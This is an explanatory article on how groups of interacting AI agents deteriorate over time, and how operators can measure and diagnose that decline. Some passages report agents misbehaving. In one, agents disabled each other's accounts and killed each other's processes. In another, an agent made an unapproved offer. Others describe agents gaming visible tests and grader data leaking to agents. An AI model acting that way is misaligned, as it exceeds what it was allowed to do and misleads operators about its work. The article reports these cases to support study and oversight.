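# How Groups of Interacting AI Agents Get Worse Over Time

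## What it means for a group of AI agents to get worse

Collective deterioration is a gradual decline in the quality of the joint work of a group of AI agents, caused at least partly by the agents' influence on one another. An agent here is a language model that acts in steps. It reads its instructions and any other text in view, uses a tool such as a code editor or a search engine, reads the result and continues. Two or more agents form a group when their outputs become each other's inputs. A group's work can go from good to poor within a week even though nobody has changed the models or the instructions and each agent would still do well alone.

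In early 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) described groups of advanced agents as "relatively rare". By late 2026 they are in ordinary use, especially in software. OpenAI built its ChatGPT advertising product with its Codex coding agents and no human-written code, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), and the speaker who described the project listed code "slop" among the ways such work fails. Cognition's commercial product Devin Bots can oversee a software project for days or weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have rival products (Shao, 2026, *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*). Individuals also run groups of agents. Zehentleitner (2026), in *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, had seven agents work in parallel and talk to each other through a 78-hour build, which took 20 to 24 hours of the developer's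 own time. Corwin (2026), in *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents*, keeps agents running around the clock on several computers, accepts about eight of their changes a day and spends an hour at night playing the game they are building. Most of these accounts come from the people who built the systems, so they are better evidence of how common the practice is than of how well it works.

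### One group over one week

Suppose eight coding agents maintain a clinic chain's booking program and run for a week without a person steering them. They share a message board and a repository, which stores the program's files and the history of every change. An agent takes a task from the board, opens some files, writes a change, runs the tests, merges the change into the common version and posts a note about it.

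An agent's context is the text it has in view while it does this: the instructions, the files it has opened, and the posts it has just read. Context has a size limit and usually disappears when a session ends. The repository and the board remain, and each is a shared record, meaning any store that several agents read from and write to.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes running 16 agents for two weeks in early 2026. Each of the nearly 2,000 sessions began in a fresh container with no context, so an agent could learn about the others' work only from the repository, which included notes from earlier sessions on progress and failed attempts. Restarting an agent in such a setup clears its context but not the others' influence, which remains in the files.

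A round is one cycle in which every agent acts once and can then see some of what the others did. Real groups seldom move in step, so an hour or a day often has to stand in for a round. The topology is the pattern of who can see whose output. In the clinic group, everyone can read everything. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin, at the software company Cursor, settled on a tree in which planning agents hand out tasks and each worker reports only to the planner that asked for the work. The workers never message one another, but they inherit one another's code, so a map of the messages alone would miss a good part of the topology.

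On Monday one agent writes a function that converts times between time zones but fails on the day the clocks change. Two other agents use it, and another recommends it on the board. By Thursday a dozen features depend on it, and agents that run into odd appointment times write small corrections elsewhere instead of fixing the function. The files are getting worse, even though none of the eight agents has become less able and each change is a reasonable response to the files as they stand.

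### Three tests

A group of agents has deteriorated collectively when its joint output has gradually worsened on a stated measure over many rounds, and would have worsened less if the agents could not influence one another.

Let Q(t) be the group's score in round t, and let S(t) be the score of the same agents on the same tasks without access to one another's output. For the group to count as getting worse over T rounds, Q must trend downward, and Q(1) − Q(T) must be larger than S(1) − S(T).

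Say that on Monday 95% of the clinic group's changes do what the task required, and by Sunday 85% do. Eight identical agents with private copies of the repository and no board go from 80% to 77%. The connected group has lost ten points and the separate agents three, so contact accounts for seven. The connected group is also still ahead on Sunday, by eight points. Deterioration concerns the direction of travel, and a group can deteriorate while remaining well worth having. (How to choose the measure, and how to build a fair comparison, are harder matters than this arithmetic suggests.)

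A small experiment by Hammond and colleagues comes close to a pure case. They had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly, in a different style each time, and tried to answer the questions from each new version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The experiment has a stated measure, the loss builds up over successive versions, and each rewrite is influenced by the one before because it starts from that text. If eight writers had all worked from the original article, each would have lost only what a single rewrite loses. GPT-3.5 is outdated, so the size of the drop doesn't reliably indicate how much current agents would lose, but the problem has the same structure whenever one agent works from another's summary.

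An earlier definition, from Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026), leaves out the agents' influence on one another. It describes drift as a progressive degradation of agents' behaviour, decisions and coherence with one another over long interactions. Rath divides drift into departure from the original intent, breakdown of consensus and the appearance of unintended strategies, which is useful as a list of symptoms. But single agents also decline as their tasks grow longer, as *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) documents, and Rath's definition would include a group whose agents each declined separately. An operator who responded by redesigning the message board would not be addressing the cause of that decline.

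### Failures of other kinds

Some groups break down all at once. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to thirty a second, and one run ended with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives a clearer example, a simulation in which agents share a resource. Round after round they harvest almost exactly the half that the resource can replace, then take nearly all of it in a single round, with no warning in the earlier trend. Gradual changes can also lead to sudden ones. Hammond and colleagues describe phase transitions, in which slow changes in a network's connections set off an abrupt change in the behaviour of the whole network.

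Other failures come from one agent's mistake. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. The purchasing agent then orders material for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. A check on the forecasting agent would have prevented all of this damage. If the inflated figure instead went into a shared file that the agents used for each later forecast, and every month's plans were further from the truth than the last, the exchange between the agents would be causing the harm. A replacement forecaster would still be using the bad file.

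Agents can also make the same mistake without any contact, because they run on the same model or share a prompt. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 created a branch (a separate line of changes in the repository) named "mvp-game-loop". Reid and colleagues call this kind of failure monoculture collapse and distinguish it from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors as they interact. Both look like agreement from the outside, but stopping agents from interacting would help only against conformity bias.

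Some groups perform badly from the start rather than getting worse over time. Lin's first design at Cursor gave twenty agents equal roles and one coordination file, which an agent had to lock before changing it. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and the twenty slowed to the pace of one to three. The remedy is to reorganise the group. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compared older and newer swarms on building the database program SQLite from scratch, and found that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

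The effect of a group's size is easy to confuse with decline over time. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, the share of proposed changes that agents merged fell as group size increased from 10 to 80 agents, steeply for the older models. Anthropic measured each share at the end of a twelve-hour run, so the results show that larger groups coordinated worse than smaller ones, but not whether any group got worse during its run.

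### Four things that can fall

Collective quality, meaning how good the joint output is on the stated measure, covers at least four different things.

The most familiar quality is accuracy, which is whether the group's answers and claims are right, as with the news articles. Variety of ideas matters when the group is supposed to explore. Researchers often measure it as effective diversity, the number of distinct ideas in a set of outputs. Variety can be low from the start for reasons other than agents influencing one another. When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that computes realistic images) or a compiler that could compile itself. Variety would get worse if the agents' projects became even more alike as they read one another's work.

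Shared work is sound if the common files, code or notes remain a good basis for the next piece of work. Near the end of Carlini's project, new features began to break existing ones often, and Carlini responded with stricter automatic testing of every change. This looks like gradual decline in a shared record. It is less clear whether contact between the agents caused it, because a single agent writing all 100,000 lines might have had the same problem.

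Adherence to rules covers both explicit instructions and ordinary limits on conduct. Anthropic had three copies of one model each move the same program to a different programming language, without telling them about the others. Over four hours, they mistook one another for saboteurs and used increasingly aggressive methods, including disabling each other's accounts and writing scripts that killed each other's processes. Because the experiment was designed to make their goals conflict, it shows how far conduct can worsen under pressure from other agents but provides little evidence of how often it does. Conduct can also recover, as 98% of runs with the newer model Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

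These qualities can move in opposite directions. If all eight clinic agents adopt the best of their eight designs for the calendar, accuracy goes up and variety goes down. Carlini asked for a compiler written from scratch, with no dependencies. The agents could not make one component small enough to start Linux on ordinary PC processors, so the finished product uses GCC, an existing compiler, for that step. This lets it start Linux but breaks the rule against dependencies. In Anthropic's game experiment, two of the newer models merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files and hardly worked with the others. A single score for "quality" would go up in all three cases.

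### Where the concern comes from

In a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues sort the dangers of interacting AI systems into three failure modes (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors. They exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one system, a test similar to asking whether influence made the difference. Two of the factors bear most directly on gradual decline: network effects, such as errors that spread, and destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops. They argue that errors that are tolerable in isolation can compound when agents use one another's outputs, so that a system works as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally. Tests on one model at a time will then miss the problem. They extend the argument to alignment, the effort to make an AI system act on the values of the people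 it serves, and hold that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can produce disastrous results together.

Reid and colleagues, at the Gradient Institute in Australia, deliberately exclude rival agents with different owners. They consider a single organisation that controls every agent, and still conclude that a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents. Of their six failure modes, conformity bias most obviously tends to worsen over time, because each agent that agrees adds to the pressure on those that have not. The idea that safe agents can form an unsafe group has since reached a wider public. Bariach and Law (2026) make the same point about alignment in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, and add that no real environment will contain only aligned agents.

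"Does not guarantee" is a modest claim, and Reid and colleagues illustrate it with invented cases. It establishes that a group needs testing as a group, but gives no reason to expect any particular group to decline, and some have held up. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and they kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate. In that task, an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the others' work. Lin's browser project is a more interesting exception because its agents built on each other's code all week, making about 1,000 changes an hour at peak. Lin reports, without giving a figure, that the error rate stayed small and constant, and that in a later run the agents restored a badly broken repository to working code within a few days. But Lin also wrote in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that the system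 still needed periodic fresh starts to combat drift.

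## Choosing what to measure and against what baseline

Before a group of agents starts work, its operator should decide what would count as deterioration. After a week there are dozens of metrics, and a few will have fallen by chance. An operator who picks the measure then can find decline in almost any run, or avoid finding it.

Accuracy, variety, soundness of the shared work and adherence to rules need separate measures. For the clinic group, accuracy could be the share of set tasks whose results pass tests hidden from the agents. To measure variety, the operator could ask all eight agents to design the same new feature and count the distinct ideas. The time needed to make a standard small change to the current repository is a rough guide to whether the shared code is still sound. To measure adherence to rules, the operator could count breaches in the action logs, such as opening a patient's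 record when the task did not require it.

Measuring even a single agent takes more than one metric. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It found that, across 15 models, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The operator of a group of agents can start with four metrics, and should record how large a drop in each would matter.

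### Repeating the same tasks

The success rate on the group's ordinary work is a poor measure of decline because the mix of tasks changes. Suppose the clinic agents succeed at 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones all week. On Monday nine tasks in ten are easy, and the overall success rate is 92.5%. By Friday most of the easy tasks are done and six in ten are hard, so the rate falls to 80% even though the agents are no worse at either kind. The success rate can also rise while the program decays, if agents choose their own tasks and leave the hard ones on the board.

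METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it measured how much AI speeds up open-source programmers. As AI use spread, some developers and tasks dropped out, possibly the ones AI helped most, so the estimate became unreliable.

Repeating a fixed set of probe tasks at intervals removes the problem. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, did this with single agents that kept a memory over 50 to 200 sessions. At each checkpoint, the agent answered held-out questions from its memory without changing that memory, and a rule rather than an AI judge compared the answers with a key. This mattered because an agent could still give a well-formed reply after its memory had lost the value it needed, and grading based on how the reply read would have missed the loss.

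A probe of a group must also leave the shared record unchanged. An operator could borrow a method from *SWE-Shift* (2026), which tests how coding agents cope when requirements change halfway through a job. It saves everything at a checkpoint, including the files, the available tools and the agent's recorded history, and then runs separate continuations from the saved state. The clinic's operator could copy the repository, the board and the agents' notes each evening, have a copy of the group attempt the same 50 tasks, and then delete the copy. The working group would never see the probes, but it might still build a feature that one of them requires, so the probes should use features that nobody plans to add.

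Questions unrelated to the group's work avoid that difficulty. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave eight copies of one model private briefs on dividing up a budget and let them talk in pairs for 30 rounds. The copies filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that had the same briefs but never talked. The shift is not necessarily a decline, and copies that spent the same number of model calls writing alone showed about three quarters of it.

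How often to probe depends mostly on cost. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) scores three-hour tasks every 30 minutes. This can reveal an agent overwriting correct work, which a single score at the end would not show.

A study should take one baseline before the agents have read any of each other's output and a second at the end of the first round. The difference between the two is the immediate effect of contact, which can be large. Only decline after the second baseline counts as gradual.

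Each baseline also needs several repeats, because agents perform inconsistently. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the score varied between identical attempts on 18% of tasks for the most consistent agent and 46% for the least consistent, though the changes nearly cancelled out when averaged over all tasks. With 50 probes and a pass rate of 90%, chance gives a standard error of up to about four points. A five-point drop from one evening to the next is therefore weak evidence of decline, much weaker than five evenings of falling scores.

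Adding agents does not help with this, because agents in a group share a history. If eight of them get worse in the same week, that is one observation, so Zheng and colleagues count whole runs rather than agents. With three connected groups and three separate ones, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs into two sets of three, so even the most lopsided result gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10. Most operators have only one group. They can show that its scores are falling, but they need another kind of evidence to explain why.

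### Counting distinct ideas

Variety is harder to score than accuracy because there is no answer key. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) presents a good measure of the same name, adapted from ecology, where researchers express a population's diversity as an effective number of species.

To compute it for *n* outputs, one first gives every pair a similarity, normally from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With text this usually means running each output through an embedding model, which turns it into a list of numbers, and measuring how closely the lists point in the same direction (their cosine similarity). The similarities fill an *n*-by-*n* matrix *K*, with ones on the diagonal. Dividing *K* by *n* gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ are never negative and add up to one. Roughly, each eigenvalue is the share of the whole set that lies along one independent direction. The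 score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If two designs have a similarity of 0.9, *K*/2 has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.45 off it, so its eigenvalues are 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 and 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05. The entropy is about 0.199, and its exponential, the score, is about 1.22, so the two designs count as a little over one idea. If the designs are unrelated, the eigenvalues are both 0.5, the entropy is ln 2, and the score is 2. For *n* outputs, the score ranges from 1, when all are the same, to *n*, when no two have anything in common.

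Average pairwise distance is simpler and more widely used. It is one minus the similarity, averaged over all pairs, and is 0.1 for the first pair of designs and 1 for the second. But it changes little when a varied group loses variety. Eight unrelated designs have an average distance of 1 and a Vendi score of 8. If the agents converge on four designs, two agents to each, the Vendi score halves to 4 but the average distance falls only to 0.86.

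The Vendi score has mostly done better than average pairwise distance in tests. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) built sets of 10,000 items at five known levels of diversity and checked whether each of 21 measures ranked the sets correctly. They advise against average pairwise distance and rank the Vendi score second as a general choice, behind a measure called Graph Entropy. However, their real text was single sentences from Wikipedia, whereas a group of agents produces a few dozen long documents.

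Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, where five doctoral students compared sets of research proposals written by groups of agents. The Vendi score agreed with the students' majority view 87% of the time. Average distance, a simpler measure, agreed 81% of the time, so it is tolerable as a quick check.

Average similarity can miss a real narrowing in what agents produce. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) had groups of two to five models discuss short labels for online comments. Average similarity ended only slightly higher than it began, but in the groups of three and five, the intrinsic dimension of the labels (roughly, the number of independent ways in which they differed) fell much more sharply.

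Whichever measure the operator picks, the embedding model and the number of outputs have to stay the same all week. When Chen and colleagues switched embedding models, the ranking of their ways of organising a group stayed the same but the scores changed. A switch in the middle of a run would therefore look like a change in the agents. The embedding must also capture the kind of difference the operator wants to measure. Su and colleagues found that an embedding designed for writing style could not detect diversity of meaning. Variety also needs a quality score next to it, as Friedman and Dieng point out, because eight agents writing unrelated nonsense would score close to the maximum of 8.

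### Rath's stability index

In *Agent Drift*, Rath offers a single ready-made index meant to cover the paper's three kinds of drift: semantic, coordination and behavioural. In semantic drift, a financial agent's reports might shift from discussing risk to discussing opportunity without anyone asking for it. In coordination drift, a router, the agent that hands out tasks, might come to favour some specialists and overload them. In behavioural drift, a compliance agent might start storing its intermediate results in the chat history, where they clutter its context, even though it has a memory tool for storing them.

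The Agent Stability Index combines twelve measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable.

| Category | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; stability of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools agents choose; in what order; with what settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Share of decisions with unanimity or a large majority; messages needed per handoff; whether agents keep to their roles |
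| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Steadiness of output length; new kinds of error; how often people have to step in |

Rath averages the three measures in each category, then adds up the weighted averages to get an index, calculated over a moving window of 50 interactions. The first 20 interactions are the baseline. An index below 0.75 for three windows in a row counts as drift.

The paper's figures all come from simulation. Rath simulated 847 workflows, with agents modelled on the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude 3 models. Detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions. Task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifted ones. Rath also simulated three remedies. Periodically condensing the agents' history cut drift by 52%, sending work to the more stable agents while resetting the others cut it by 63%, and adding examples from the baseline period to the prompts cut it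 by 70%. All three together cut it by 81.5%.

These numbers reflect the simulation's assumptions, so an operator cannot use them to estimate how quickly real agents drift or whether condensing their history would help. The paper's limitations section is easy to misread as describing real deployments, because it mentions data from financial services and observation windows of 18 months. The comparison between drifted and stable systems is also partly circular. Drifted systems have about three times as many human interventions per task, but the intervention rate is one of the twelve measures used to classify systems as drifted or stable.

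The list of measures is still a useful guide to what to log. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent metrics, classes four of the twelve as measures of consistency, meaning whether an agent gets the same results under identical conditions, which fairly describes much of the index. Consistency is different from quality, so if the clinic agents found a better way to test their changes, their tool use would shift and the index would drop.

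The weighted total can also hide a large change in a single measure. Each coordination measure has a weight of one third of 0.25, so if one fell from perfect to zero, an index of 0.94 would drop only to about 0.86, well above the alarm threshold. An operator would do better to plot the measures separately and investigate a sudden change in any of them.

Twenty interactions is also rather late for a baseline. In the label discussions that Parfenova and colleagues ran, the sharpest narrowing came with the first exchange, so a baseline taken later would already include it.

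### Scores that hold up while quality falls

More agreement between agents raises Rath's index, and many operators would also take it as a sign that the group is probably right. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on medical exam questions in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*. Three agents answered each question alone, read a short summary of all three analyses, and answered again. With Qwen3-32B on US licensing questions, the share of questions with a unanimous answer rose from 81% to 97%, but the accuracy of the unanimous answers fell from 90% to 85%. The group was unanimous and wrong on 8% of questions before the exchange and 15% after it.

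The experiment also tested how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. Before the exchange, a randomly chosen wrong answer had less agreement behind it than a randomly chosen right one 62–69% of the time, counting ties as half, across three models and two sets of questions. Afterwards the figure was 54–57%, where chance would give 50%. Dissenters gave way to the majority almost as readily when they were right as when they were wrong. The models are small or old by current standards, and the experiment covers a single exchange, so it provides little evidence of how agreement behaves over a week.

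As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording each agent's vote before it sees the others', which takes little extra work. This probably works less well over time in a long-running group, because agents that have read the same board for days are no longer independent even when they vote in private. Fresh agents that have never seen the board would give more independent votes.

AI judges have a related weakness in that they may make the same mistakes as the agents they grade. Operators often use them when they can't write an answer key. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, the same model wrote the proposals and scored their quality. They acknowledge that the scores carry the usual biases of automatic judges, and their human check covered diversity but not quality.

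Using several judges helps less than expected. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By a standard formula, nine such judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Changing the type of judge may not help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and general language models made errors in the same places.

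A judge that is consistently too harsh does little to distort measurements of change, because it marks early and late work equally harshly. The greater risk is that the group's work drifts towards mistakes the judge can't detect. If the clinic agents come to assume that every day has 24 hours, a judge that makes the same assumption will keep giving them full marks. An answer key avoids this problem. Where none exists, people should check a random sample of the work at every checkpoint, including some that the judge scored with high confidence.

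Averages can also hide a decline that affects only part of the work. Say ten of the clinic's 50 probes change between Monday and Friday, five from fail to pass and five from pass to fail. The average stays the same, but if the five new failures all involve cancelled appointments, the clinic has a serious problem. The operator needs to see the result of each probe, and how often the group succeeds on every attempt as well as on at least one.

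An agent's rate of solving tasks at least once in several runs can be much higher than its rate of solving them every time. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of everyday office work, the best agent solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. On the tasks it attempted three times, it solved 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time. It solved 32 tasks on some runs but not others, and in 16 of these the agent did something the task prohibited during a failing run, such as making an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved. Reliability can also fall while best-case performance barely changes. When *Claw-Eval* (2026) made the agents' tools fail increasingly often, success in all three tries dropped sharply, but success in at least one, which is what an operator measures by rerunning a failed job until it works, stayed nearly the same.

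Finally, agents can learn to pass the tests they can see, whether or not the program works. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests, which combine the same features the way a real user would. If the clinic group passes 96% of visible tests and 93% of hidden ones on Monday, and 99% and 84% on Sunday, the gap has grown from 3 points to 15, even though the visible score has improved.

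Hidden tests must be kept from the agents, which takes some work. When *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* scored agents at intervals during a task, grader data leaked from one phase to the next. Its developers then isolated the scoring from the agents' processes and checked whether agents in successful runs had accessed the answers. The risk is greater in a group with a message board, because one agent that finds the tests can tell all the others.

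## Telling group decline from the decline of a single agent

Falling scores on a fixed set of probes show that a group is getting worse, but not that its agents are making one another worse. The eight clinic agents might have declined just as far working alone. Four comparison runs help distinguish group decline from individual decline. In the first, a single agent does the work with the group's total compute. In the second, the same number of agents work without contact. In the third, the group stays together, but the operator wipes its shared record each round. In the fourth, the operator swaps one agent in the group for a fresh copy.

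The table continues the clinic example, with invented figures for the share of changes that do what the task required.

| Run | Monday | Sunday | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group as it normally works | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| One agent with the group's total compute | 88% | 84% | 4 points |
| Eight agents without contact | 80% | 77% | 3 points |
| The group, with its shared record wiped every night | 84% | 80% | 4 points |
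| A fresh copy that joins the group on Sunday | – | 84% | – |

Results like these would suggest that the shared record is the main source of the loss. They would also show that three or four points of the loss would occur even with a single agent.

### How far one agent declines by itself

An agent can fail at long tasks without becoming less reliable. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, from first to last, and can't undo a mistake, it will complete 100 steps without error only 37% of the time (0.99 to the 100th power). Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that agents' success rates on research-engineering tasks fit well with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, built small games in which a program can work out the best move at any point, and found that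 their agents often failed to finish despite high accuracy per step.

Some agents become less reliable as they work. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* covers 10,664 runs of nine models, each working alone, on four kinds of synthetic task. In three of them, the agent received a stream of operations and had to track account balances, the value of a variable, or edits to a short string. In the fourth, it had to follow a hidden chain of nodes, calling a tool at each step to find the next one, so it could not plan the route in advance. A simulator scored every run against the correct answer. Tasks had between 2 and 32 steps, except the hidden chain, which stopped at 16 because the budget ran out.

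Seven of the nine models solved the two-step chain every time. None solved more than a third of the 16-step chains. Four of them show the pattern:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

These percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a constant success rate per step described the decline better than a straight line or a sudden drop did. Within long runs, however, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so part of that fall may come from early errors that were repeated in every later answer.

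A long run gives an agent more steps to take and more text to read. To help separate these effects, the same experiments included versions of the streamed tasks with a shortened history and versions with all the operations in a single prompt. Success fell faster as tasks grew when the history was shortened. With a single prompt, it started lower and fell at about the usual rate. This suggests that the number of steps does more harm than the length of the context. But shortening the history also removed some of the agents' own earlier work, so the results don't rule out harm from long contexts.

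The models are small or old, so their collapse within 16 steps is not a good guide to how current agents perform. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) report in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that GPT-5 could add up more than 2,100 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy.

Earlier evidence came from conversations. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the instructions for six tasks either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came over several turns. Combining the same pieces in one message did not cause a comparable drop, so missing information was not the reason. *Geometry of Divergence* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the explanation as models answering too early and then relying too much on earlier turns that may be wrong. Laban and colleagues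 compared two ways of giving instructions, so their results don't show a steady decline over a long job.

A lone agent's mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over 100 turns, and edited the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even very large models, which stayed almost perfect when the history was correct, got worse when it contained errors. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, perhaps because they worked out each turn without looking back at their old answers. Accelerating errors in a group therefore don't prove on their own that the agents are influencing one another.

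Success rates by task length don't show how an agent's reliability changes during a task either. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord (2026) dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded that agents fail less often per minute as they proceed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same success rates are compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Suppose half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and half carry 10%. Agents mostly fail the hard tasks early, so nearly all the tasks still going after an hour are easy ones. The overall failure rate therefore falls, even though the rate within each task is constant.

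Zhao's remedy is to score the same steps in a short and a long version of the same task. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps of a calculation right when the task ended there. When the task continued to step 48, 573 got those steps right. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for most of the difference. An operator comparing a group with separate agents should likewise give both the same tasks, score them at the same checkpoints, and compare the results task by task.

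### One agent with the group's total compute

If a lone agent given the same total compute declines as much over the week as the group does, the length of the job is enough to explain the decline. If the group declines more, contact between agents may be the cause, but the lone agent also differs in holding the whole job in one context and never having to divide it up. The run also shows whether the group is worth its cost.

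Equal compute is hard to arrange. In *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), five copies of a small model debated each question for three rounds. The debate took 15 calls to the model but used as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as 22 independent answers, because each agent also had to read what the others had written. *PACE* proposes that if a lone agent matches the group on less compute, the group added nothing, but if the lone agent loses on less compute, the result shows very little. In nine earlier studies, groups beat a single attempt by one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage vanished when the group was compared with a vote over independent attempts. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this is not the rate for the whole field.

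Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched thinking tokens, the ones a model spends on intermediate reasoning before it answers. They gave a single agent and five kinds of group the same budgets, on questions that require several facts in sequence. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the results were:

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Best kind of group |
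|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

The group's win at 100 tokens means little because neither side could reason usefully on that budget. The budgets are also approximate for the two Gemini models, whose visible reasoning stopped well short of the limit.

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage through lost information. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent has in view, and *M* the messages that pass between agents. The messages are computed from *C*, so they can't contain more information about the answer than *C* does:

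I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, and real models don't. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a group that worked in sequence did better than the single agent. The group also did better when they masked 70% of the tokens, but not when they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences. The inequality doesn't apply to a group whose agents look up facts that were never in *C*.

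Other comparisons favour the group. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports gains of 1.3 and 2.7 points for two kinds of group over independent attempts with comparable compute. In *AgentRadio*, Ren, Zang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain on 124 hard questions about large codebases. Four agents that exchanged messages as they worked answered 62.1% correctly, at $19.45 a question. Six separate runs by one agent cost $17.76, and the best run got 37.9%.

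Picking the best whole run is a weak way to spend six times the money, because it doesn't combine the six answers to each question. Better evidence that the messages helped comes from four agents that split up each question and then worked without talking. They got only 39.5%, although they also spent much less.

All these experiments compare final scores on single tasks, but an operator who suspects deterioration needs to compare how quickly performance changes over many tasks. The lone agent should therefore work through the same queue as the group, with the same probes along the way. If it is given as much compute as eight agents, it may take about eight times as long, so it makes more sense to compare the two after the same number of completed tasks than after the same number of days.

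### The same agents without contact

Separate agents are the closest match to the group. Each agent gets a private copy of the repository and the board, and everything else stays the same. These agents' scores are the S(t) in the definition of collective deterioration.

Running the agents separately tests for a common cause, meaning a shared model or prompt that leads agents to the same mistake, as with Anthropic's 18 identical branch names. If separate agents make a mistake as often as connected ones, contact is not needed to explain it. If the separate and connected versions run at the same time, the comparison also accounts for tasks getting harder later in the week and for a provider changing the model without announcing it.

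The overlap between agents' errors can reveal problems that their average score hides. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, debate was about as accurate as a vote among independent attempts (56.7% against 58.1%, within the margin of error). But the five debating agents ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, about seven times the 2.4% rate for five independent attempts.

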